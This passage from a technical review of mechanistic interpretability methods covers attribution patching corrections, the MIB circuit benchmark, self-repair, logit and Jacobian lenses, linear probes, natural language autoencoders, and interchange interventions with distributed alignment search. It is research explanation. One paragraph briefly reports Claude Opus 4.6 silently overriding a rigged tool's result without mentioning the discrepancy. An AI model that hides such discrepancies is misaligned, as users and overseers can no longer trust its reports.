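| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction works very well on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, swapping the names moves the activations so far that a single step overshoots. On factual recall, where Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one, the correction hardly reduces the error, so even corrected gradients are weak evidence for that task.

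Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|), which compares the missing term with the estimate. It is 0.5 for the overestimate in the one-number example. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 ranked seventh in importance on IOI by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. The head's warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

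Patching a few components can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the estimation errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They patch a small sample of components that covers the whole range of estimates, then shift every unpatched estimate by the sample's median error. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. The sample has to be representative. When they used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the error on IOI nearly doubled.

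Both strategies found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so this correction helps more with measuring effects than with finding those neurons. Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing errors from earlier prompts, which cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI.

### What the MIB benchmark found

Accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a good circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test the circuits themselves. Their circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks the model's connections or components. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures faithfulness f at each size. The main score is the area between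 f and its ideal value of 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the connections. The best possible CMD is 0. Another score, CPR, is the area under f. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer may have f = 1.3, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is therefore better for explaining the model's whole algorithm, and CPR is better for finding the components that help it answer correctly.

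| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching of connections, with integrated gradients over inputs, generally did best across the benchmark. Ranking whole components did poorly, probably because adding a component to a circuit adds all its outgoing connections.

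Surprisingly, real patching of connections was the best method on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen. On a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it separated the circuit's connections from the others less well than a random ranking did. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also point to a deeper limitation. Patching tests connections one at a time, but removing many together can have a different effect. Gradient methods share this limitation, so it can't fully explain why they did better.

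Arora and colleagues later added RelP results for Llama-3.1 8B to the benchmark. RelP had the best or second-best CMD on every task, but its average of 0.08 matched that of ordinary attribution patching, and integrated gradients over inputs averaged 0.10. RelP's large advantage in correlation therefore doesn't appear on this benchmark, which ranks connections between whole heads and MLP blocks.

### Self-repair

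Even an exact measurement can make an important component look unimportant because of self-repair, in which later components change their output when an earlier one is missing and partly restore the answer. The backup heads of GPT-2 small on IOI are a well-known example.

Suppose head X directly adds 2 logits to the right answer. A researcher ablates X, and the logit difference falls by only 0.5 because a later head, Y, now adds 1.5 more logits. A ranking based on this result would count only a quarter of X's actual contribution. The researcher can detect this repair by comparing the fall of 0.5 with the 2 logits X adds directly, or by holding Y at its original output while ablating X, which makes the difference fall by the full 2.

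Redundant heads, such as P and Q in the model constructed earlier, produce the same misleading result even without self-repair. Ablating the suspected components together can reveal both redundancy and self-repair. Gradient methods have the same problem, because they also estimate the effect of changing one component at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their models. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, ablating the heads for one of the three reasoning decisions hurt Qwen3-8B and phi-4 about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating the heads for all three decisions did more damage. They suggest that the remaining reading heads had been compensating until the larger ablation removed them too. But the larger ablation removed about three times as many heads, so the greater damage is not strong evidence of compensation by itself.

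### A practical order of work

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses, with stronger methods to check them. Combined with the later results, that advice gives a procedure that moves from cheap tests to expensive ones:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching or RelP, using many prompt pairs and both patching directions. Keep a long list, since a false alarm costs only an extra patch but a missed component may never come up again. Patch a random sample of low-scoring components to see how often the screen misses something.

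2. Confirm the shortlist with real patches in both directions, and then test the components as a group. Compare the group with the same number of random heads from the same layers. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated about 3% of phi-4's heads, its accuracy fell close to chance on two logic benchmarks, to 35% and 41%, while ablating as many random heads had little effect. They used zero ablation, which may do some damage of its own.

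3. Test the connections between the confirmed components with path patching. Twenty heads have at most 190 pairs to check, compared with 9,504 in the whole of GPT-2 small. To claim that two heads communicate directly, hold the other components fixed.

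## Reading what the located components represent

Decoding methods suggest labels for the heads, MLP blocks and residual stream positions that causal localization has picked out. The methods take different inputs, and their outputs support different hypotheses:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | One head and one prompt | A weight for each pair of positions | The head moves information between these positions |
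| Strongly activating inputs | One neuron or direction and a large body of text | The passages where it is most active | It responds to something these passages share |
| Logit lens | One activation | A ranked list of words | The activation already favours these words as the next token |
| Jacobian lens | One activation and a matrix for its layer | A ranked list of words | The activation tends to make the model produce these words, now or later |
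| Linear probe | Many activations with labels | An accuracy and a direction | A linear classifier can recover the label here |
| Model trained to describe activations | One activation | A short text | The activation has something to do with these themes |

### Attention patterns and activating inputs

An attention pattern suggests where a head gets its information, but not how much comes from each position, because the output also depends on the vectors the head copies. If position j has weight αⱼ and the head turns the residual stream there into the vector vⱼ, the head adds Σ αⱼvⱼ to the current position. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token of a prompt, where vⱼ has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on "keys", where vⱼ has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "keys" one of length 0.5, so most of the output comes from "keys" despite its smaller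 weight. The pattern also doesn't show what information the head copies. A head that attends to "keys" could be copying the word itself, its grammatical number or its position.

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. This method also works for any direction v in the residual stream, whose activation at token t is the dot product hₜ·v. In an example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", which suggests the label "city names", though "place names" would fit just as well. The top examples also leave out inputs that activate the direction more weakly.

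Researchers can score such a label by giving it to a second model, which predicts how active the direction will be on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Existing labels for a set of features in Llama-3.1-8B, found with a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts), averaged only 0.43 on this test. Some of the shortfall may come from the second model's prediction errors, but a label that sums up the top examples well can still miss much of what activates a direction.

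### Reading an activation as words

The **logit lens** applies the model's own output step too early. It takes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and scores every word w as if no later layers existed:

score(w) = u(w) · norm(h)

Here u(w) is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of w, and norm is the model's final normalization. The same product, applied to one head's output, gives that head's direct contribution to the logit. The logit lens works well in late layers. In earlier layers, the model may store a word along a direction that the output step can't read until later layers convert it.

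The **Jacobian lens**, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, estimates this conversion. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the stream would change the final stream at the same position and at later ones. It averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J:

score(w) = u(w) · norm(Jh)

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so that Jh = h.

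A constructed example shows how the logit lens and the Jacobian lens differ. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, a middle layer represents "spider" as h = (3, 0), and later layers add the first coordinate to the second. The output step reads "spider" only from the second coordinate, so u(spider) = (0, 1). Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The later layers turn (3, 0) into (3, 3), and J does the same, so the Jacobian lens gives a score of 3. In a real model, the conversion differs from prompt to prompt, and J is only the average.

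On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers expressed part of the activation as an amount of "spider" plus an amount of "ant". They then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

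An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output. On prompts like the spider one, it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps, which makes it less useful for finding them.

In their basic forms, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can show only single-token concepts, and the Jacobian lens is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, so a concept's absence from a lens's output is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, but numbers appear in the Jacobian lens's output only once the model is asked how long the lines are.

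### Linear probes

A linear probe needs labelled examples. The researcher collects activations a from prompts with and without some property and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·a + b)

is close to 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent (σ squeezes any number into that range). A simpler version skips the fitting and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. Probes can test for any property the researcher can label, including ones with no single-word name. But the researcher has to think of the property first, and the probe is an extra piece of machinery that may compute something the model never does.

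A probe's direction is also less well defined than its accuracy. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a truth probe at different regularization strengths, which control how strongly training penalizes large weights, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed a lot. At the strongest setting, their overlap with the unpenalized probe's top 30 was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. They therefore based their main analysis on a published truth direction that has no regularization setting.

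### Descriptions in words

Some researchers train language models to describe activations. The most ambitious version so far is the natural language autoencoder from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a text z. The second reads only z and produces a reconstruction ĥ(z) of the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². The trained autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance in activations.

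These descriptions are useful for generating hypotheses. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with a separate method that traces influence between features, and found that the earlier answer did outweigh the tool's result.

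The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the input text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the input text, because there is no ground truth for claims about the model's reasoning.

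### Several readings of one attention layer

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows how combining readings can narrow a label. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, and prompts that contain passages in different languages. In the main task, a table in the prompt pairs languages with symbols, for example "Spanish → 7", and the model has to give the symbol for the passage's language. A control task has the same answer format but asks a question that doesn't depend on the language.

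Patching identified the attention block in layer 39, at the position of the question in the prompt. The block could be writing a language name copied from the table, a signal that an answer is due, the answer symbol, or the language of the passage there.

The Jacobian lens results count against the first two. Around this layer, the name of the passage's language ranks far higher in the main task than in the control, with a peak difference of roughly 3,000-fold at layer 41. Both tasks have the same format and both prompts include the table, so neither the answer format nor the printed name can explain the difference. When Mazaheri put the table in only one of the prompts, the measured effect grew by 26%.

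A linear probe on the stream at this position supports "language" as the label. It identified the language with 81% accuracy when the prompt asked for the language directly and 58% in the control, compared with 5% for guessing. But the control result means some information about the language is present even when the task doesn't need it, and the probe can't show what layer 39 adds.

To fill this gap, Mazaheri replaced the block's output with the output from a donor prompt, whose passage was in another language, and read the stream a few layers later. This shifted the lens ranking by a factor of about 40 in the main task, but only about 1.25 in the control. So the block carries language information mainly when the task requires it.

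The two remaining labels, "the answer symbol" and "the passage's language", predict different mistakes because every prompt has its own random table. If a patch carried the donor's answer, the model would give the donor's symbol, but if it carried the donor's language, the model would look up that language in the table in its own prompt and give a symbol that appears nowhere in the donor's prompt. Patches at layer 36 produced the symbol for the donor's language 11 percentage points more often than the average of the other wrong symbols, while patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect. This modest effect at layer 36 favours "the passage's language".

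The readings don't show where the block gets the language from. The passage is the natural guess, but patching there changed nothing. Mazaheri also warns against treating the strength of a lens reading as a measure of how much the model uses the information. Three components changed the reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold.

### Controls

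**Shuffled labels** show how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. Mazaheri retrained the language probe on randomly reassigned labels, chose the best layer by the same rule, and got accuracy of up to 9%, above the nominal chance level of 5%. Picking the best of many layers inflates accuracy by chance, so the real probe has to beat 9%. For an intervention, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same size.

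**Simple baselines** show whether an elaborate method adds anything. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to label features of its own activations. The model's labels scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels. Reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so a method can get much of the score without any insight into the new feature. For a verbal description, the obvious baseline is another model that reads the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would probably do well on their tests.

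A natural language autoencoder needs a further baseline because its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not accurate description. Training normally starts from summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used deliberately false summaries instead to train an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. This autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are far more accurate than those of either Qwen autoencoder, so these exact rates don't apply to it.

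**Held-out prompt templates** guard against a probe that has learned the wording of its training prompts. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes settled gains and losses from ones that are still open, such as a fall in the price of shares that the owner hasn't sold. They built the direction from 756 pairs of prompts and tested it on pairs written by a different model, DeepSeek. It ordered 26 of 28 pairs correctly. It also got 9 of 12 further pairs that asked for a decision right, but 12 pairs are too few to conclude much.

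**Inputs chosen to break the label** are the most informative of these controls, because they separate explanations that agree on ordinary prompts. "The bus near the door" did this for the toy model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such an input on an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka", and the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before that word, which is evidence against the word being the trigger. The researchers later found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

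### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A label can pass all these controls and still be irrelevant to the behaviour, because the component may matter for something else it carries.

A model can represent the same information in two tasks but use it in only one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with passages in languages such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the model continued the passage or checked it for a switch of language. The model must use some information about the language to write fluent Spanish, but apparently not the part the lens detects.

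In the same paper, the researchers split each probe for an unspoken middle step, such as the spider, into two parts. A few lens vectors could reproduce one part, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens readings fixed. So most of what these probes picked up had little effect on the answer by itself.

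The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in September 2026 has a similar split, since the features it shares with the model affect the output far more than its other features do. But removing the probe's whole direction still flipped 18% of outputs. The problem was ranking features only by how closely they align with the probe. The top 16 in that ranking flipped 6.1% of outputs, compared with 17.6% for the top 16 in a ranking that also counted each feature's activity. A probe can therefore help find the features a model uses, provided that the researcher doesn't rely on its weights alone.

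Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared lenses and a probe on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained largely on Italian text. They tried to mislead the model with prompts containing false statements, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". On 29 of 125 prompts, the model answered as if the falsehood were true, and they checked whether each method could still detect the truth in the model's internal states.

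| Method | Detected the truth | False alarms on true prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 of 29 | not applicable |
| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | not applicable |
| Linear probe, same layers as the lenses | 14 of 29 | 5 of 20 |
| Linear probe, its best layer | 18 of 29 | 4 of 20 |

The Jacobian lens did significantly better than the probe on the same layers, but its leads over the logit lens and the probe's best layer could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because a lens succeeds if the correct word is among its top ten, while the probe only has to classify the prompt's statement as true or false.

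Davide and Collovà then took the 25 prompts where the true answer had been readable with the Jacobian lens and removed one direction from the stream in layers 19–29. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the false word corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing the probe's direction or a random direction corrected none. Removing the logit lens's direction worked about as well as removing the Jacobian lens's, so the newer lens may have helped with reading the stream but did not help with intervening on it.

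They conclude that being able to decode truth doesn't give control over what the model says. That is right as a general caution, but their test put the probe at a disadvantage. The probe was most accurate at layer 10 (77%), and its accuracy had fallen to about 61% in the layers where they removed its direction. A direction for falsehood in general is also a less precise target than the direction for one false word.

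Walsh and Barkett could also read their direction for settled outcomes on new prompts, and they tested whether pushing the model along it changed how much the model would bet or how much risk it would take. Across 648 prompts, the median change was zero at every strength. The average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose whichever way they pushed, by 7 francs one way and 12 the other.

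Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked this gap across eight training checkpoints in each of six Pythia models. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, probes recovered the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.99 (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). Pushing the model along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all early in training, it made the right answer less likely. It made the right answer more likely only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

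Xun's summary is that representations become readable before they become causal. The results support the claim about readability better than the claim about causality, because in most models the direction never became causal. The probes' near-perfect performance at step 1,000 may also reflect differences in prompt wording more than anything the models had learned to compute.

### When a failed intervention says little

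These null results may be due to poor interventions. Suppose a component stores a noun's grammatical number twice, as (z, z), where z is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the next layer reads only the second copy. A probe that uses only the first copy is always right, but pushing the activation along the probe's direction, (1, 0), does nothing, even though the model uses the noun's number and reads it from this component. The failure rules out the first coordinate as a cause, but not the noun's number.

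An intervention can also fail because it acts at the wrong layer or position, or with the wrong strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing a description and using the edit to steer the activation, which worked about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been reconstructed imperfectly. In the Jacobian lens study, swapping one concept for another across 16 kinds of question worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps involving number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers outside what the lens can read or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

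Xun answers this objection by pointing out that stronger pushes had no more effect than weak ones, and that the claim covers only simple pushes along a probe's direction. That is a fair defence of the narrow claim. But in the two largest models, the measurement noise was about 0.03 on the answer score, too high to detect even the largest effect found anywhere in the study, which was 0.016.

Walsh and Barkett argue that even a push that was too weak would have had opposite effects in opposite directions, but a very weak push could have no visible effect either way. They also tried the direction on an easier task, asking the model whether an outcome was settled. The strongest push raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. This is weak evidence, because the prompts had a formatting fault and the direction came from a slightly different set of data, but it suggests that the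 push barely affected even the judgement it was supposed to control. Walsh and Barkett accept that their result may be specific to one layer and one position.

A null result is much more convincing if the same kind of intervention has been shown to work elsewhere. Davide and Collovà checked this for their lens directions. On 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, removing the direction for the true word made that word disappear from 99 answers, while removing a random direction made it disappear from 3. They report no similar check for the probe's direction.

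When pushing a component's activation along a probe's direction doesn't change the model's answer, activation patching can help explain why. If replacing the whole activation does change the answer, the component matters, but probably not because of what that direction represents. If replacing it has no effect either, the component may be irrelevant to the task, or another component may be compensating for the change.

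## Testing the proposed algorithm and revising it

Once the located components have labels, a researcher can combine them into a short program with named variables, called the high-level causal model. The program predicts what the network will output after interventions the researcher hasn't tried yet, so each new intervention tests the proposed algorithm. When a prediction fails, the network's actual output often helps the researcher find the faulty part of the algorithm.

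### A model with three variables

Suppose a small network reads four letters. It answers "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair of letters match or if neither does, and "no" if exactly one pair matches. A researcher proposes this high-level causal model:

- P is +1 if the first two letters match and −1 otherwise.
- Q is +1 if the last two letters match and −1 otherwise.
- Y = P × Q is the answer, with +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

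Correct answers alone can't show that the network uses the proposed algorithm. It could instead count the matching pairs and answer "no" when the count is one, since both methods give the same answer on every prompt.

An interchange intervention, which is activation patching aimed at a single variable, can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the base prompt is AABC and the activation thought to hold P comes from DEFF. AABC has P = +1 and Q = −1, while DEFF has P = −1 and Q = +1, so the answer to both is "no". With P from DEFF and Q from AABC, Y = (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the proposed model predicts "yes". Both prompts contain one matching pair, so if the network stored only a count of matching pairs, no swap between them could produce "yes".

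In general, for a base prompt b, a source prompt s and a variable X, the prediction is

N(b, with the activation for X taken from s) = H(b, with X taken from s)

where N is the network's output and H is the output of the high-level causal model. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which this equation holds.

The test is based on causal abstraction. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into values of the model's variables, and intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't show where each variable is, so researchers also need an alignment, which assigns each variable its own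 separate part of the network. In practice they usually compare only final outputs on a sample of prompts. An IIA of 100% means that the high-level model fits under the interventions they tried, but other algorithms may fit equally well.

The alignment can fail even when the algorithm is right. Suppose the network's hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = P + Q and h₂ = P − Q, and the output step answers "yes" when |h₁| > |h₂|. If all four combinations of P and Q are equally common, testing different candidates for P gives these results:

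| Activation swapped | Answer to AABC with the value from DEFF | IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | no | 50% |
| Second neuron | no | 50% |
| Both neurons | no | 50% |
| The combination h₁ + h₂ | yes | 100% |

Guessing would also score 50%. Neither neuron encodes P by itself, and swapping both neurons copies Q as well as P. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2P, so swapping the sum changes only P.

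### Searching for the subspace that holds a variable

In a trained model, nobody knows the right combination in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by training. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and DAS learns a rotation of the activation there. For each pair of prompts, it rotates both activations, copies the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the later layers. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible.

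When k = 1, DAS looks for a single direction v of length 1, and the new activation is

h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

For the four-letter network, the solution is v = (1, 1)/√2. AABC gives h_b = (0, 2) and DEFF gives h_s = (0, −2), so h_new = (−2, 0). Now |h₁| is larger than |h₂|, and the network answers "yes".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to trace where GPT-2 small represents whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause of an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt. At the final token, IIA for this variable was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8 (counting from zero), 48% in the output of that layer's attention block and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. The attention block therefore seems to write most of this information. No single head in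 the layer scored above zero, which suggests that several heads carry the variable together.

The MIB benchmark also has a track for methods that locate causal variables. Each method receives a high-level causal model and must find the features of an activation that hold a named variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. MIB scores the features with interchange interventions. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. But DAS trains on the kind of output the benchmark scores, and a direction that produces the right output may not be one the network normally uses.

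### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. Causal scrubbing, from Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), tests whether everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant can change without affecting the output. For each component in the hypothesis, the researcher names the property of the prompt that it should depend on. The method then replaces the component's activation with one from a random prompt that shares this property. It works backwards from the output, applying the same rule to each component's inputs. Components outside the hypothesis receive activations from any random prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

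In the four-letter network, the answer to AABB should stay "yes" when the combination for P comes from KKLM and the combination for Q comes from RSTT. A hypothesis that left out Q would allow the combination for Q to come from any prompt, and the network would then be right only half the time.

Causal scrubbing is worse at catching unnecessary detail. Suppose the researcher claimed that the first combination depends on exactly which two letters the prompt begins with. This claim would pass the test because replacements would come only from prompts that begin with the same letters, which have the same P. An interchange intervention that swaps P between prompts with different letters would show that the exact letters don't matter.

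### How language models track characters' beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) used interchange interventions to test an algorithm from story to answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. In the basic version, neither character can see the other, so the right answer is "unknown" when the question is about the other character's container. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of these questions correctly. The interventions used only stories for which the model had answered correctly.

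The proposed algorithm works with order instead of names. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind in the story. It then finds the answer in two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

1. **Binding lookback.** The token for each drink stores the IDs of its character and container. The model compares them with the IDs of the character and container in the question, and retrieves the ID of the matching drink.
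2. **Answer lookback.** The model uses the drink's ID to find the drink in the story and copy its name.

To test the second step, they asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The counterfactual story mentioned Carla and the cup first and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run. If that activation holds the name of a drink, the model should answer "tea". If it holds the ID "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

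Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the final token first holds the drink's position in the story, and the model converts that position into a word between layers 52 and 56. Measuring only whether activation patching made "coffee" less likely would have shown an effect in both ranges, but not that the effects differed.

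The binding step allowed a test in which the algorithm predicts no change. The model is supposed to copy each character's and container's ID to two places, the drink's token and the question. Swapping the IDs at their source should change both copies together, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. If the drink tokens are held at their original values, only the copy used by the question changes, and the model should name the other drink. Both predictions held. The full set of experiments gives this sequence:

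| Information | Token that holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the characters and containers | The characters and containers themselves | 20–34 |
| The same IDs, stored with the drink's ID | The drink | 33–38 |
| ID of the drink that answers the question | The final token | 34–52 |
| Name of that drink | The final token | After 56 |

In a second version, a sentence states that one character can see what the other does. Llama answered 92% of these questions correctly. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model marks this sentence with a visibility ID and later uses the ID to retrieve information about the character being watched. Changing the visibility sentence from "cannot observe" to "can observe" should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching that sentence produced this change in layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens did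 so after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens worked throughout. This fits a lookup that needs two matching copies of the ID. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the lookup retrieves the watched character's ordering ID.

Most of these experiments used 80 pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty in such scores. With n randomly chosen tests, the true average lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured one with at least 95% confidence. For 80 tests, that is about 15 percentage points. If all 80 tests succeed, an exact calculation gives a tighter range, from 95.5% to 100%. Both ranges apply only if the researcher fixes n in advance instead of stopping when the score looks good. They also cover only the kind of swap that was sampled. Asiaee notes that swapping each variable with probability 0.1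 tests a much weaker claim than swapping with probability 0.5.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but for these models they swapped whole activations instead of searching for the subspace that holds each variable. Qwen also used the mechanism for stories with three characters who can't see one another. In BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, the ID of the answer appeared at the final token in layers 33–51, almost the same range as before, but in a different subspace. The evidence for the order of steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular direction. The published algorithm defines an answer only when the IDs in the question match those stored with a drink, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

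### Can a swap work through a dormant pathway?

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted output, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can find one the network doesn't use. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

In normal use, x reaches the output only through h₃. h₁ varies with x, but the output step doesn't use it. h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if changed. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, and patch along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for x = 5 by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, so judging by the output alone would wrongly suggest that the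 model normally uses this direction to carry x.

An MLP block leaves a lot of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps a block's 3,072 neurons to 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for name order on IOI, one in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and one in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

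| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole block slightly helps the original answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (Later components read the residual stream in many ways, so for this direction "ignored" means ignored by the three heads that copy the name.)

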